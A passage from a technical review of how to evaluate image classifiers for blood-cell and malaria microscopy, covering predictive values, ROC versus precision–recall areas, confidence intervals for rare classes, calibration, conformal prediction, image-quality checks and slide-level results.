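Hou and colleagues applied this formula to MalariaNet's slide-disjoint results, a sensitivity of 93.94% and a specificity of 97.41%. At 1% prevalence, 10,000 tests would include 100 cases and 9,900 negatives. The network would detect 94 of the cases and wrongly flag 256 of the negatives, so its positive predictive value would be 94 out of 350, or 27%. The table also gives the negative predictive value, the chance that a negative result is correct, and repeats the calculation for the sensitivity of 74.0% and specificity of 82.7% measured on another laboratory's images.

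| Prevalence | Positive result correct | Negative result correct | Positive result correct, other laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 99.9% | 4% |
| 10% | 80% | 99.3% | 32% |
| 20% | 90% | 98.5% | 52% |
| 50% | 97% | 94.1% | 81% |

The last row corresponds to a balanced test set such as the NIH cells. The 97% precision there does not reveal the drop to 27% in a clinic where the condition is rare.

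A balanced set can also mislead a team about which improvement to pursue. Raising either MalariaNet's sensitivity or its specificity by two percentage points would raise accuracy on the balanced set by one point. At 1% prevalence, the extra sensitivity would leave the positive predictive value at 27%, while the extra specificity would raise it to 62%.

These percentages combine error rates for single cells with the prevalence of malaria among patients, as if each patient were one cell, and Hou and colleagues do not correct for this. A network that wrongly flags 2.59% of uninfected cells would flag about five in every 200 cells from a healthy person, so diagnosing malaria whenever any cell is flagged would label almost everyone as infected. In a patient with one infected cell in 50,000, fewer than one flagged cell in 1,000 would contain a parasite. Calculating a predictive value for patients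 requires sensitivity and specificity measured on patients.

The Ghanaian blood-donor study did measure them. Malaria Screener flagged 118 donors, of whom 7 were infected, so its positive predictive value was 6%.

### The dispute over ROC and precision–recall curves

Metrics based on a confusion matrix describe performance at one cut-off. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) at every cut-off. The area under it, the AUC used in earlier sections, is the chance that a randomly chosen blast scores higher than a randomly chosen cell of another type. A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall, and average precision is the usual estimate of the area under it. Both curves require the network's scores, because a single confusion matrix gives only one point on each.

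In the bell-curve example, the ROC area is 0.98 and the precision–recall area is 0.68. If half the cells were blasts, the ROC area would stay the same and the precision–recall area would rise to 0.98.

Many researchers conclude that the ROC area overstates a classifier's performance when one class is rare. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on imbalanced classification, cites an influential 2015 study by Saito and Rehmsmeier to argue that the common class can dominate the ROC area, so a large improvement on the rare class hardly changes it. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) adds that much of the ROC curve may be irrelevant in practice. In the blast example, a false-positive rate of 10%, which looks low on the plot, means 990 false alarms for at most 100 blasts.

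McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the conclusion. They show that the two areas differ mainly in how they weight false positives:

$$\text{ROC area} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right], \qquad \text{PR area} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

Here *t* is the score of a randomly chosen blast, 𝔼 is the average over all blasts, and FPR(*t*) is the share of other cells that score above *t*. The precision–recall area divides FPR(*t*) by the share of all cells that score above *t*. In the example, dividing by that share multiplies the false-positive rate by 164 at a score of 3.03 but only by 13 at 1.50, so errors near the top of the ranking count far more than errors lower down.

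Suppose a classifier ranks ten cells from most to least likely to be a blast, and the only two blasts are in second and tenth place. The ROC area is 0.44 and the average precision is 0.35. Moving the upper blast up one place raises the ROC area to 0.50 and the average precision to 0.60. Moving the lower blast up one place instead also raises the ROC area to 0.50, but raises the average precision only to 0.36. However, the low rank of the second blast is the more worrying error for a laboratory trying not to miss leukaemia.

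McDermott and colleagues recommend the area under the ROC curve when missed cases are harmful or when nobody knows how a model will be used. They prefer the area under the precision–recall curve when false positives are expensive and only the highest-scoring cases will be followed up, as in choosing molecules for costly experiments.

They also warn that selecting models by precision–recall area can favour groups with higher prevalence. In a simulation with one group at 5% prevalence and another at 1%, they repeatedly made small random changes to a model's ranking and kept the best version. Selecting by precision–recall area improved the ranking in the first group but, in the more realistic of two set-ups, worsened it in the second. Selecting by ROC area improved both. Results on four real tabular datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. A malaria team that pools images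 from a high-transmission clinic and a low-transmission one could have the same problem.

The preference for the area under the precision–recall curve has spread partly by repetition. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that state this preference. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only works that do not make the claim.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, also defend the ROC area. In their view, it measures how well a model separates two groups, but no value of it shows that the model is useful, whether or not the classes are balanced. They object that the precision–recall area ignores true negatives, who in medicine are people spared an unnecessary intervention. They make an exception for tasks such as lesion detection, where true negatives can't be counted. Finding parasites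 in a whole field of view is such a task, which justifies using average precision in the magnification experiments.

The choice between the area under the ROC curve and the area under the precision–recall curve often matters less in practice than the argument suggests. *Resolving power* (2023) explains that the two areas can rank a pair of models differently only if the models' curves cross. The precision–recall curve is also hard to estimate when the rare class has few examples, which is when researchers most often recommend it.

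A laboratory will run its classifier at one cut-off, and neither area measures performance at that cut-off. In the table of cut-offs, a classifier with an ROC area of 0.98 has a precision of 80%, 42% or 12%, depending on the cut-off. The ROC area is a reasonable way to compare how well two networks rank cells, provided the team also reports precision and recall at the chosen cut-off and at a realistic prevalence.

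### Fifteen plasma cells and two prolymphocytes

Suppose a classifier finds 12 of the 15 plasma cells in the WBCBench test set, a recall of 80%. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives 60% to 100%, but it is unreliable for so few cells. If the classifier found all 15, the formula would give an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

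Here *p* is the measured recall, *n* is the number of cells and *z* is 1.96. When a classifier finds 12 of 15 cells, the interval runs from 55% to 93%. The table applies the formula to a recall of about 80% in other WBCBench classes. The class sizes are real, but the numbers of cells found are invented.

| Class | Found | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| Prolymphocyte | 2 of 2 | 34–100% |
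| Plasma cell | 12 of 15 | 55–93% |
| Promyelocyte | 38 of 48 | 66–88% |
| Band neutrophil | 110 of 138 | 72–86% |
| Blast | 722 of 902 | 77–83% |

Recall measured on two prolymphocytes can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the first row shows a perfect result instead of 80%. A classifier that misses most prolymphocytes could still find both of these. If a classifier finds none of the 15 plasma cells, its true recall could be as high as 20%.

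Narrowing the interval for plasma cells to about 5 points on either side would take about 250 plasma cells, or about 270,000 images at their frequency in this test set. Researchers could still measure recall with far fewer images by deliberately collecting extra plasma cells, but they would then have to recalculate precision for the natural frequency.

These intervals also treat cells as independent. If most of the 15 plasma cells come from one or two patients, the real uncertainty is greater.

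This uncertainty affects the overall macro-F1 score because each of the 13 classes has equal weight. Prolymphocytes alone can change the score by up to 7.7 points. A classifier that finds one of the two prolymphocytes without a false alarm gains 5.1 points over one that finds neither, which is more than the 3.8 points that separated fourth place from tenth.

The bootstrap method described earlier, which resamples the test images, doesn't solve the problem. If a classifier finds both prolymphocytes in the test set, every resample that contains a prolymphocyte gives a recall of 100%, and about one resample in seven contains none.

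André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested how often confidence intervals contain the true value. For each of 19 trained models on each of 12 classification tasks, almost all outside microscopy, they fitted a distribution to the model's scores. They treated that distribution as the truth and drew thousands of artificial test sets from it. With 10 images per test set, the 95% Wilson interval for accuracy contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while the intervals from two common bootstrap methods did so 91% and 88% of the time. Above about 25 images, the difference was negligible.

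Confidence intervals for balanced accuracy needed about 150 test images to be as reliable as those for accuracy were with 50. The datasets where accuracy intervals failed badly with 50 test images were all imbalanced. These tasks had at most six classes, so reliable intervals are probably even harder to get from a 13-class test set with two prolymphocytes.

### The cost of each error

Missing a blast is usually worse than raising a false alarm. If it is *c* times as bad, the total cost of a classifier's errors is

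$$\text{cost} = c \times FN + FP$$

With *c* = 9, the cost is 900 for the program that finds no blasts, and 471, 322 and 724 for the cut-offs of 3.03, 2.30 and 1.50. The cut-off of 2.30 is the best possible for this value of *c*, yet no metric in the table of cut-offs ranks it first. Accuracy corresponds to *c* = 1, and balanced accuracy, like inverse-frequency weights, to *c* = 99. Shirdel, Di Mauro and Liotta (2026) argue more generally, in *A framework for binary classification evaluation metrics*, that accuracy, precision, recall and F1 all involve assumptions about relative costs that are not always visible.

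Using balanced accuracy means assuming that every class matters equally. On WBCBench, missing one prolymphocyte lowers the score as much as missing 451 blasts or 4,094 segmented neutrophils. Giving rare cells some extra weight is sensible because they barely affect ordinary accuracy, but these ratios come from the number of images in the test set, not from any judgement about patients.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend net benefit, which expresses the same costs in units of true positives:

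$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here *n* is the number of cases and *t* is the probability at which the user would act. A *t* of 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true positive, so each false alarm subtracts one-ninth of a true positive. At the cut-off of 2.30, the 106 false alarms subtract about 12 from the 76 blasts found. This is equivalent to finding 64 blasts with no false alarms, compared with 48 at a cut-off of 3.03 and 20 at 1.50.

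Clinicians rarely agree on one value of *t*. For a model that predicts before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, doctors from several countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. Van Calster and colleagues therefore plot net benefit over the whole range and check that it is higher with the model than with treating everyone or treating no one.

Ordinary metrics can get worse when a model improves. The same ovarian model underestimated the risk of cancer in a new group of 894 women. After the researchers corrected its probabilities, more women exceeded the 10% threshold, which produced more false alarms. Most summary measures at that threshold, including F1, became clearly worse because they do not account for the decision to accept nine false alarms for each cancer found.

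With more than two classes, the cost can depend on which classes the network confuses. Calling a band neutrophil segmented usually matters less than calling a blast a lymphocyte. The expected cost adds up every kind of confusion:

$$\text{EC} = \sum_i \pi_i \sum_j c_{ij}\,r_{ij}$$

Here *r*ᵢⱼ is the share of class *i* that the classifier labels as *j*, *c*ᵢⱼ is the cost of that error, and πᵢ is the frequency of class *i*. A team can use class frequencies from the intended clinic instead of the test set. Agreeing on the costs is harder. They also depend on the unit of decision, because missing one blast out of 50 on a slide may not change the patient's diagnosis, while missing the only one might.

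### What to report

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) gives the most broadly based guidance on metrics for medical images, agreed by 73 experts through surveys and workshops. For classifying whole images, including single-cell crops, it recommends one metric across all classes, which should be expected cost if some confusions are worse than others. Because such a metric can hide poor performance on one class, it also recommends a metric for each class at the chosen cut-off, such as an F-score, and a metric over all cut-offs, normally the area under the ROC curve. It recommends checking calibration too where the predicted probabilities matter.

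Later guidance by Van Calster and colleagues disagrees about F1, although Van Calster also contributed to *Metrics Reloaded*. They compared 32 measures, and F1 was the only one that failed both of their tests. A model that gives the true probabilities can get a worse F1 than one that gives false ones, and F1 mixes statistical accuracy with usefulness without stating how much each kind of error matters. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), reaches the same conclusion. Their advice concerns yes-or-no decisions about patients, so it applies more directly to diagnosing malaria than to a competition to classify 13 cell types.

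Papers should also explain what they mean by "macro". Opitz (2024) complains that many papers rank systems by macro metrics without stating what they expect from those metrics. The formula for macro F1 can also vary. Tian and colleagues average the F1 scores of the classes, which gives the WBCBench winner 0.777, while the harmonic mean of its macro-precision and balanced accuracy would give 0.784. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) advises teams to fix such definitions before the analysis and to report every later change.

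For a blood-cell classifier, a minimum report would contain:

- the full confusion matrix, with the number of cells and patients in each class
- recall and precision for each class, with intervals that allow for several cells from one patient
- the cut-off or decision rule, the data used to choose it, and the relative costs it assumes
- the class frequencies in the test set and those expected in use, with precision recalculated for the latter.

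At the cut-off of 2.30, the entry for blasts would give a recall of 76 out of 100 (interval 67–83%) and a precision of 76 out of 182 (35–49%), with both intervals calculated as if the cells were independent. It would also include the assumption behind the cut-off, that a missed blast is nine times as bad as a false alarm. In a laboratory where only one white cell in 1,000 is a blast, the expected precision would be 7%.

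## Confidence scores, image-quality checks and referral to a human

In that laboratory, about 13 of every 14 cells labelled as blasts would be false alarms, and someone would have to check every labelled cell. The network's confidence scores could shorten this work by showing which predictions to doubt. These scores are often useful on images like those in the training set, but on another laboratory's images they can stay high while accuracy falls. A clinic therefore also needs to check the images, set a rule for turning cell predictions into a slide result, and keep comparing the software with expert readings.

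### Calibration error and rare classes

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort *N* predictions into bins by confidence. For each bin *m*, they compare the mean confidence *c* with the share of correct predictions *a*, and weight the gap by the number of predictions *n* in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert a_m - c_m\rvert$$

The following counts are invented and describe 1,000 white cells.

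| Confidence | Cells | Mean confidence | Correct | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 55% | 5 |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 74% | 6 |
| 90–100% | 700 | 98% | 95% | 3 |

The calibration error is 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.7 × 3, or 3.8 percentage points (0.038). An overall error this low can include a much larger error for one class. Suppose the network labelled 20 of the 700 cells in the last row "blast", also with 98% confidence, and only 10 of them are blasts. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 48 points for these 20 cells and 1.7 points for the other 680, so the gap for the whole row is still only 3 points.

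*Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision* (2026) measured this effect outside microscopy, with a network that labels each pixel of an ultrasound image as lesion or background. The calibration error was 0.020 over all pixels but 0.169 in the lesion area, because background pixels, which the network labels with reliably high confidence, dominate the average.

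One remedy is to also report the calibration error of the worst class, as *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (2026) does for five classes of cervical cell images. This still requires enough examples, since accuracy measured on 15 plasma-cell calls is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. According to Albzour, studies of leukaemia cells routinely omit calibration.

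### Rescaling confidence with a temperature

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. It divides every raw score *z* by one number, the temperature *T*, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two classes have scores of 4 and 0, the network's confidence in the first is 98%. Dividing the scores by a temperature *T* of 2 lowers it to 88%, and a *T* of 0.5 raises it to 99.97%. The team chooses the *T* that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labelled validation images. Changing *T* doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

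Temperature scaling can work very well on images from the same source. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) cites earlier work by the same research group in which it cut calibration error on cervical cells by 85% to 95%. However, some published gains are overstated. The study that reported the worst-calibrated class used the same images for evaluation and for choosing between scaled and unscaled probabilities based on their calibration error.

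A single temperature cannot make a network more confident about common cells and less confident about rare ones. In the ultrasound study, using one temperature for the whole image raised the overall error from 0.020 to 0.024, while varying the temperature across the image roughly halved the error overall and in the lesion area. A blood-cell team could fit one temperature per class, but a dozen validation images would be too few to give a reliable value for a class.

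A temperature also cannot fully undo the distortion from class weights or balanced sampling, because that distortion adds a constant to a class's log-odds, whereas a temperature multiplies them. In *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026), three networks trained with weighted sampling on 962 cervical images were underconfident, and the best temperatures were below 1. Changing the loss weights can also shift calibration error from one class to another. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), which covered the classification of clinical conditions, not microscope images, the rare class had the largest calibration errors. Giving that class more weight reduced its error but increased the common class's.

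Temperature scaling also assumes that a given score will correspond to the same accuracy on future images as on the validation images. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) tested this on chest X-rays by fitting temperatures at one site and applying them at another. Calibration error changed little and in no consistent direction, but confidence in wrong answers rose because the fitted temperatures were below 1, which pushed all predictions towards the extremes.

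### Ensembles and sets of possible classes

An ensemble is a group of networks trained from different random starting points or on different parts of the data. Averaging their probabilities often improves calibration, and disagreement among the networks can mark doubtful images. In *How to learn with intentional mistakes*, Mayer and colleagues accepted a tissue image only if all 15 networks in an ensemble agreed. Accuracy on the accepted images approached 100% at most sites, but the rule left more than half of the images unclassified.

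This approach depends on the networks making different mistakes on unfamiliar images. If all 15 rely on the same stain colour, they can all give the same wrong answer. Mayer and colleagues reversed some training labels, partly to make the networks disagree more often.

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible classes that should contain the true one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. The class-wise version works as follows:

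1. Set aside labelled images that played no part in training.
2. For each image, calculate one minus the probability the network gives the true class.
3. For each class, find the threshold that about 90% of its images stay within. With *n* images, this is the value in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, when the values run from lowest to highest.
4. For a new cell, include every class for which one minus its probability is within that class's threshold.

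A laboratory could accept a set that contains only "basophil" and send one that contains both "band neutrophil" and "segmented neutrophil" to a person. A set can also be empty, and the laboratory would send that to a person as well.

Ordinary conformal prediction uses one threshold for all classes and guarantees only average coverage across them. It could include the right answer for 90% of all cells while excluding it for every plasma cell. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee therefore fails when class frequencies change, even if the images do not. Class-wise thresholds avoid that problem, but they still assume that cells of each class will look as they did in the calibration images. A new stain breaks this assumption, and the paper recommends collecting a new calibration set for each new setting.

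The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage from a single small set can fall well below the target. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) repeatedly drew calibration sets of different sizes from tissue images. With 10 images, 19% of the sets gave thresholds that included the true class less than 85% of the time. With 200 images, none did. The 19% is close to the expected rate. For a 90% target, the threshold from 10 images is the highest of the 10 values, so coverage falls below 85% when all 10 come from the lowest 85% of values. The chance of that is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

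With fewer than nine calibration images of a class, no finite threshold can guarantee 90% coverage, so the method must include that class in every prediction set. WBCBench has 14 training images of prolymphocytes, and a team would have to set aside at least nine of them for calibration to avoid this.

### Four malaria networks under artificial noise and blur

Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether confidence scores can be used to detect failure as malaria images get worse. They fine-tuned four networks on images of single cells from the NIH set, and all four reached 95.8% to 96.3% accuracy in cross-validation. They then degraded the images with Gaussian noise (random variation in every pixel), salt-and-pepper noise (random pixels turned black or white) and blur, each at six strengths.

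They conclude that confidence falls faster than accuracy and that a clinic could therefore use it to decide when to call for human review. The table gives accuracy, then mean confidence, in percent.

| Network | Salt-and-pepper noise, 10% of pixels | Heaviest blur | Heaviest Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95 / 88 | 91 / 90 | 73 / 85 |
| MobileNetV3 | 99 / 92 | 89 / 80 | 70 / 74 |
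| EfficientNet-B0 | 95 / 79 | 83 / 84 | 51 / 69 |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | 99 / 92 | 87 / 90 | 57 / 83 |

The conclusion holds for moderate salt-and-pepper noise, where confidence is below accuracy for every network. At the heaviest Gaussian noise, confidence is above accuracy for every network, so confidence scores give the weakest warning in the conditions where a clinic would most need one.

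The choice of test images also favours the conclusion. Each network's score comes from 100 images that it had classified correctly before they were damaged. This selection sets the starting accuracy at 100%, while confidence starts at about 97%, so even a well-calibrated network would look underconfident at first.

The definition of confidence is also in doubt. The paper describes it as the probability given to the true class. With two classes, that probability is at most 100% for a correct answer and 50% for a wrong one, so the transformer, with 57% accuracy, could average at most 78.5%. Its reported average is 82.6%, so the researchers may have recorded the probability of the predicted class instead.

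Kanamugire and Djoumessi also examined explanation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. Grad-CAM, one method for making these maps, ranked pixels similarly in clean and mildly damaged images, with a correlation above 0.9. The correlation fell as the damage increased, and the researchers report that maps became unreliable at noise levels where accuracy was often still fairly high. A clinician could then see a correct answer beside a plausible but misleading map. The researchers advise clinics to use low confidence and visible image damage as triggers for review, and not to rely on the maps as a second check.

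It is unclear whether the networks had trained on the test images. The paper lists 27,560 training images and 15,832 test images, but the public set holds only 27,558 in total. At least one copy of the set lists 13,780 files per class instead of 13,779, which would account for the two extra. The training set therefore appears to be the entire public set, and the paper does not state where the test images came from. If they came from the same set, the networks had trained on the clean version of every test image.

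The cross-validation results don't depend on those test images, but slide leakage may affect them. The paper describes folds balanced by class and does not mention keeping each patient's images in the same fold. *Towards Transparent Diagnostics* (2026) confirmed that a random split by cell puts images from all 200 patients in the NIH set in both the training and test data.

In tests by Igwezeke and colleagues, good calibration in the laboratory didn't predict good calibration on real field images. Their plain network had a calibration error of only 0.016 on NIH cells, but it stayed about 95% confident on the Ugandan images, which it often misclassified. Label smoothing was the best calibrated of their five methods on the Ugandan images but the worst on NIH cells, with an error of 0.037.

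Tests on artificially damaged images can give false reassurance because the damage changes so little. A noisy NIH crop still shows one centred cell from a thin smear, with the same stain and camera as the training images. Noise weakens the features the network uses, which tends to bring the class scores closer together and lower confidence. A different stain or smear type can instead strongly activate those features for the wrong reason. For example, a dark speck of dye may get a high parasite score, which the softmax will turn into high confidence.

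### Checking the image before classifying it

Because confidence can stay high on unsuitable images, a clinic can test image quality separately. A quality gate for blood smears could have these steps:

1. Measure sharpness, for example by how much each pixel differs from the average of its neighbours. Basophil granules raise this value, so the gate should judge a whole field and not one cell.
2. Measure the optical density of white-cell nuclei. These should stain darkly on every slide, so pale ones suggest a weak stain.
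3. Look for bubbles, debris and overlapping cells with a classifier trained on examples of each.
4. Choose a response that fits the fault. Refocus and retake a blurred image, move to another field if there is debris, and stain a new smear if the nuclei are pale.
5. If the second attempt also fails, send the slide to a microscopist and record "no result", never "negative".

The fourth step requires the gate to identify the fault as well as detect it. *Equipping Computational Pathology Systems with Artifact Processing Pipelines* (Kanwal, Khoraminia and colleagues, 2024) describes such a gate for tissue slides. It combines separate networks for blur, folds, air bubbles, damaged tissue and stray blood, and reports the percentage of the slide each fault affects. On unseen data, it had a sensitivity of 97.9% and an F1 of 86.2%. If both figures describe the detection of faulty patches, its precision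 was about 77%, so nearly a quarter of the patches it removed were usable.

Another design adds a low-quality class to the classifier itself. Reinecke, von Spreckelsen and colleagues (2022), in *Novel rapid intraoperative qualitative tumor detection by a residual convolutional neural network*, used Raman microscopy, which forms an image of unstained tissue from the way its molecules scatter laser light. During brain operations on 94 patients, a ResNet labelled small patches of each image as tumour, non-tumour or low quality. The software dropped the low-quality patches and averaged the probabilities of the rest. In three cases, the network classified a whole area as low quality, and the team scanned a fourth area of the specimen.

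The "low quality" class was the least reliable of the three. A neuropathologist judged nine of 402 images to be low quality, and three versions of the network gave the same label to only five, five and six of them. With nine images, a result of five is compatible with a true sensitivity from 27% to 81%. Such a class also covers only the faults in its training examples. For malaria, some examples could come from the National Library of Medicine's thin-smear photographs, in which debris, air bubbles and stain precipitation are marked.

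Removing poor images doesn't necessarily make a classifier more accurate. Mayer and colleagues applied two published quality-control programs, HistoQC and PathProfiler, to their images of ovarian tissue. Accuracy did not change at the two main sites, and rose slightly at the outside hospital with PathProfiler for some splits of the data. A pathologist agreed with only about three in five of HistoQC's rejections. Disagreement among the 15 networks was a better guide, probably because it reflects how hard an image is for the classifier to label rather than how untidy it looks.

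### Whose cells and slides the gate rejects

A confidence threshold tends to reject rare classes most often, because networks usually give them lower confidence scores. In a hypothetical set of 9,900 ordinary cells and 100 blasts, a threshold rejects 3% of the ordinary cells and 40% of the blasts, yet the overall rejection rate is only 3.4%. If the network correctly identifies 57 of the 60 remaining blasts, its sensitivity is 95% on accepted cells but only 57% on all blasts. This does no harm if a haematologist examines the 40 rejected blasts. If the software leaves them out of the count instead, it omits 40 blasts because of the threshold and only 3 because of misclassification.

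Researchers usually summarize the performance of confidence gates by ranking predictions by confidence, plotting the error rate among accepted cases against the share accepted, and taking the area under the curve. Like accuracy, this area mostly reflects results on common cells, so it can look excellent even when the gate rejects most cells of a rare class.

Rejection rates can differ as much between clinics as between classes. For example, a well-equipped hospital and a rural clinic with an old stain might each have 50 infected patients. If an image-quality check rejects 2% of slides at the hospital and 30% at the clinic, and the classifier detects 95% of infections on the accepted slides at both, it finds about 47 infections at the hospital and 33 at the clinic. The published sensitivity would still be 95% for both. The clinic with the worst slides may also have the fewest microscopists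 to read the rejected ones.

Automated screening can also reject good slides because they are unfamiliar. Mayer and colleagues' ensemble rejected the fewest images from whichever site had supplied its training data and the most from the outside hospital, whose slides pathologists had mostly rated good or medium. PathProfiler, which its developers had tested only on prostate tissue, accepted 730 (about 45%) of that hospital's images, compared with about 68% of those from the main collection.

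A useful report would give the rejection rate by true class, clinic and reason for rejection, both before and after retakes. It would also give sensitivity for accepted cases alone and again with every unresolved case counted as missed.

### From cell errors to a slide result

MalariaNet's error rates showed that a single suspicious cell is not enough to call a slide positive. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a classifier would label about 100 of 10,000 uninfected cells as infected. An infection at the useful limit of 100 parasites per microlitre (one infected cell in 50,000) would add only 0.2 true detections on average.

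The software can instead call a slide positive only when the count clearly exceeds the expected background. If errors are independent, the background varies by about 10 cells, so an excess of 30 would be convincing. At a sensitivity of 95%, an excess that large requires about 32 infected cells in 10,000, or 16,000 parasites per microlitre, which is 160 times the useful limit.

Errors on the same slide are correlated, which makes the problem worse. If debris raises the false-positive rate from 0.5% on a clean slide to 2% on a dirty one, the number of false positives per 10,000 cells rises from 50 to 200. An infected patient with a clean slide can therefore have fewer cells flagged than a healthy person with a dirty one. Photographing more cells reduces the random variation but not this difference between slides. To detect light infections from single cells, a network needs a false-positive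 rate well below 1 in 50,000, or a second, stricter check on each suspected parasite.

Seidu, Issah and colleagues (2026), in *On-Device Multi-Species Malaria Detection with Uncertainty-Calibrated Slide-Level Aggregation*, addressed the slide result directly. Their smartphone program finds parasites of four species and white blood cells in photographs of thick smears, without an internet connection. It adds up the confidence of each detection instead of counting every detection as one, so a doubtful parasite at 30% adds only 0.3. Two factors fixed on validation images (1.306 for parasites and 1.128 for white cells) correct for the resulting undercount. The parasite density then follows from WHO's formula, which assumes 8,000 white cells per microlitre:

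$$\text{parasites per microlitre} = \frac{\text{parasites}}{\text{white cells}} \times 8{,}000$$

The program estimates a 95% interval for the density by bootstrapping over the slide's images. The microscopist can stop after three or more images if the interval is narrower than 30% of the estimate or 500 parasites per microlitre, whichever is larger.

The program also ranks images for review. An image moves up the list if its detections have low confidence, its parasite count differs from the slide's average, it seems to contain several species, or it shows no white cells. The reviewer can delete, relabel or add parasites, and the program updates the slide result at once.

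The table shows results on 50 simulated slides of each size. A negative underestimate means that the program estimated too many parasites.

| Images per slide | Average underestimate, plain counts | Average underestimate, weighted counts | Intervals containing the true value | Median interval width (parasites per microlitre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.4% | −0.5% | 80% | 49,345 |
| 10 | 15.0% | 4.5% | 88% | 36,946 |
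| 15 | 9.7% | −1.8% | 94% | 29,766 |

Plain counting overcounted white cells by 20% but parasites by only 5%, and weighted counts removed most of the resulting bias. The intervals were too narrow with five images, mostly on slides with few white cells. They were also too wide for the stopping rule to be very useful. An interval of 29,766 satisfies the rule only if the estimate is at least about 99,000 parasites per microlitre. Each image takes about 10 seconds to process, so the 100 fields that WHO requires for a negative result would take about 17 minutes.

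The simulated slides mix images from different patients because the researchers had no patient identifiers. They expect real slides to give better correlations. But the intervals could be less reliable on real slides, because a pale stain affects every image from a slide, and resampling those images cannot reveal an error they all share.

The paper mentions no slides from uninfected people, so the program's specificity for patients is unknown. Weighted counting alone does not solve the background problem, because five false detections at 30% confidence on a slide with 200 white cells would give a density of about 78 parasites per microlitre. The program would still need a tested threshold below which it reports a slide as negative.

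### Expert review and monitoring in use

Blood-cell analysers already combine software with human review. The Sysmex DI-60, for example, finds white cells on a stained smear, photographs them and proposes a class for each. A laboratory worker then looks through the photographs, grouped by proposed class, and confirms or corrects the classes before releasing the result. This review matters most for atypical and rare classes, on which Tian and colleagues describe the performance of commercial analysers as limited.

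A reviewer who checks only the cells labelled "blast" will remove false alarms but won't find a blast among 200 cells labelled "lymphocyte". A laboratory that reviews only flagged cells therefore also needs to check a random sample of the others. If an expert examines 300 accepted cells and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. But if 1% of cells are blasts, that sample contains about three of them, too few to measure how many the network misses. Reviewing every cell for which "blast" was the second most likely class would find more of the missed blasts.

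After deployment, a laboratory can track some warning signs without new labels, including the background colour, the darkness of white-cell nuclei, sharpness, rejection rates and the share of cells in each class. Suppose the image-quality check normally rejects 20 of 500 images a day (4%). If images failed independently, chance alone would rarely push the count above 33, so a higher count would deserve attention. But images from one slide tend to fail together, so the laboratory should base its actual limit on its own daily records.

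These signs show that something has changed but not whether the change matters. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested two statistical change detectors on tabular COVID-19 data. Both raised an alarm for every task, so they could not distinguish harmless changes from disastrous ones. The prediction sets were designed to contain the right answer 90% of the time, but they did so between 12% and 100% of the time, depending on the task. Mean confidence is no better as an alarm if it stays near 95% on images the network cannot classify correctly.

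Control slides can help find the cause. If the software's results change on a stored slide it has read before, the likely cause is the microscope, camera or software, although the stain on old slides also fades. If the results stay the same on the stored slide but change on a freshly stained control smear, the stain is the more likely cause.

Before a laboratory changes its microscope or stain supplier, it can test the old and new setups on smears from the same patients and have an expert label the cells that the network classifies differently. The expert should also label a random sample of the other cells, because the network can make the same mistake with both setups. The laboratory would then refit the temperature, the conformal thresholds and the limits of the image-quality check on images from the new setup.
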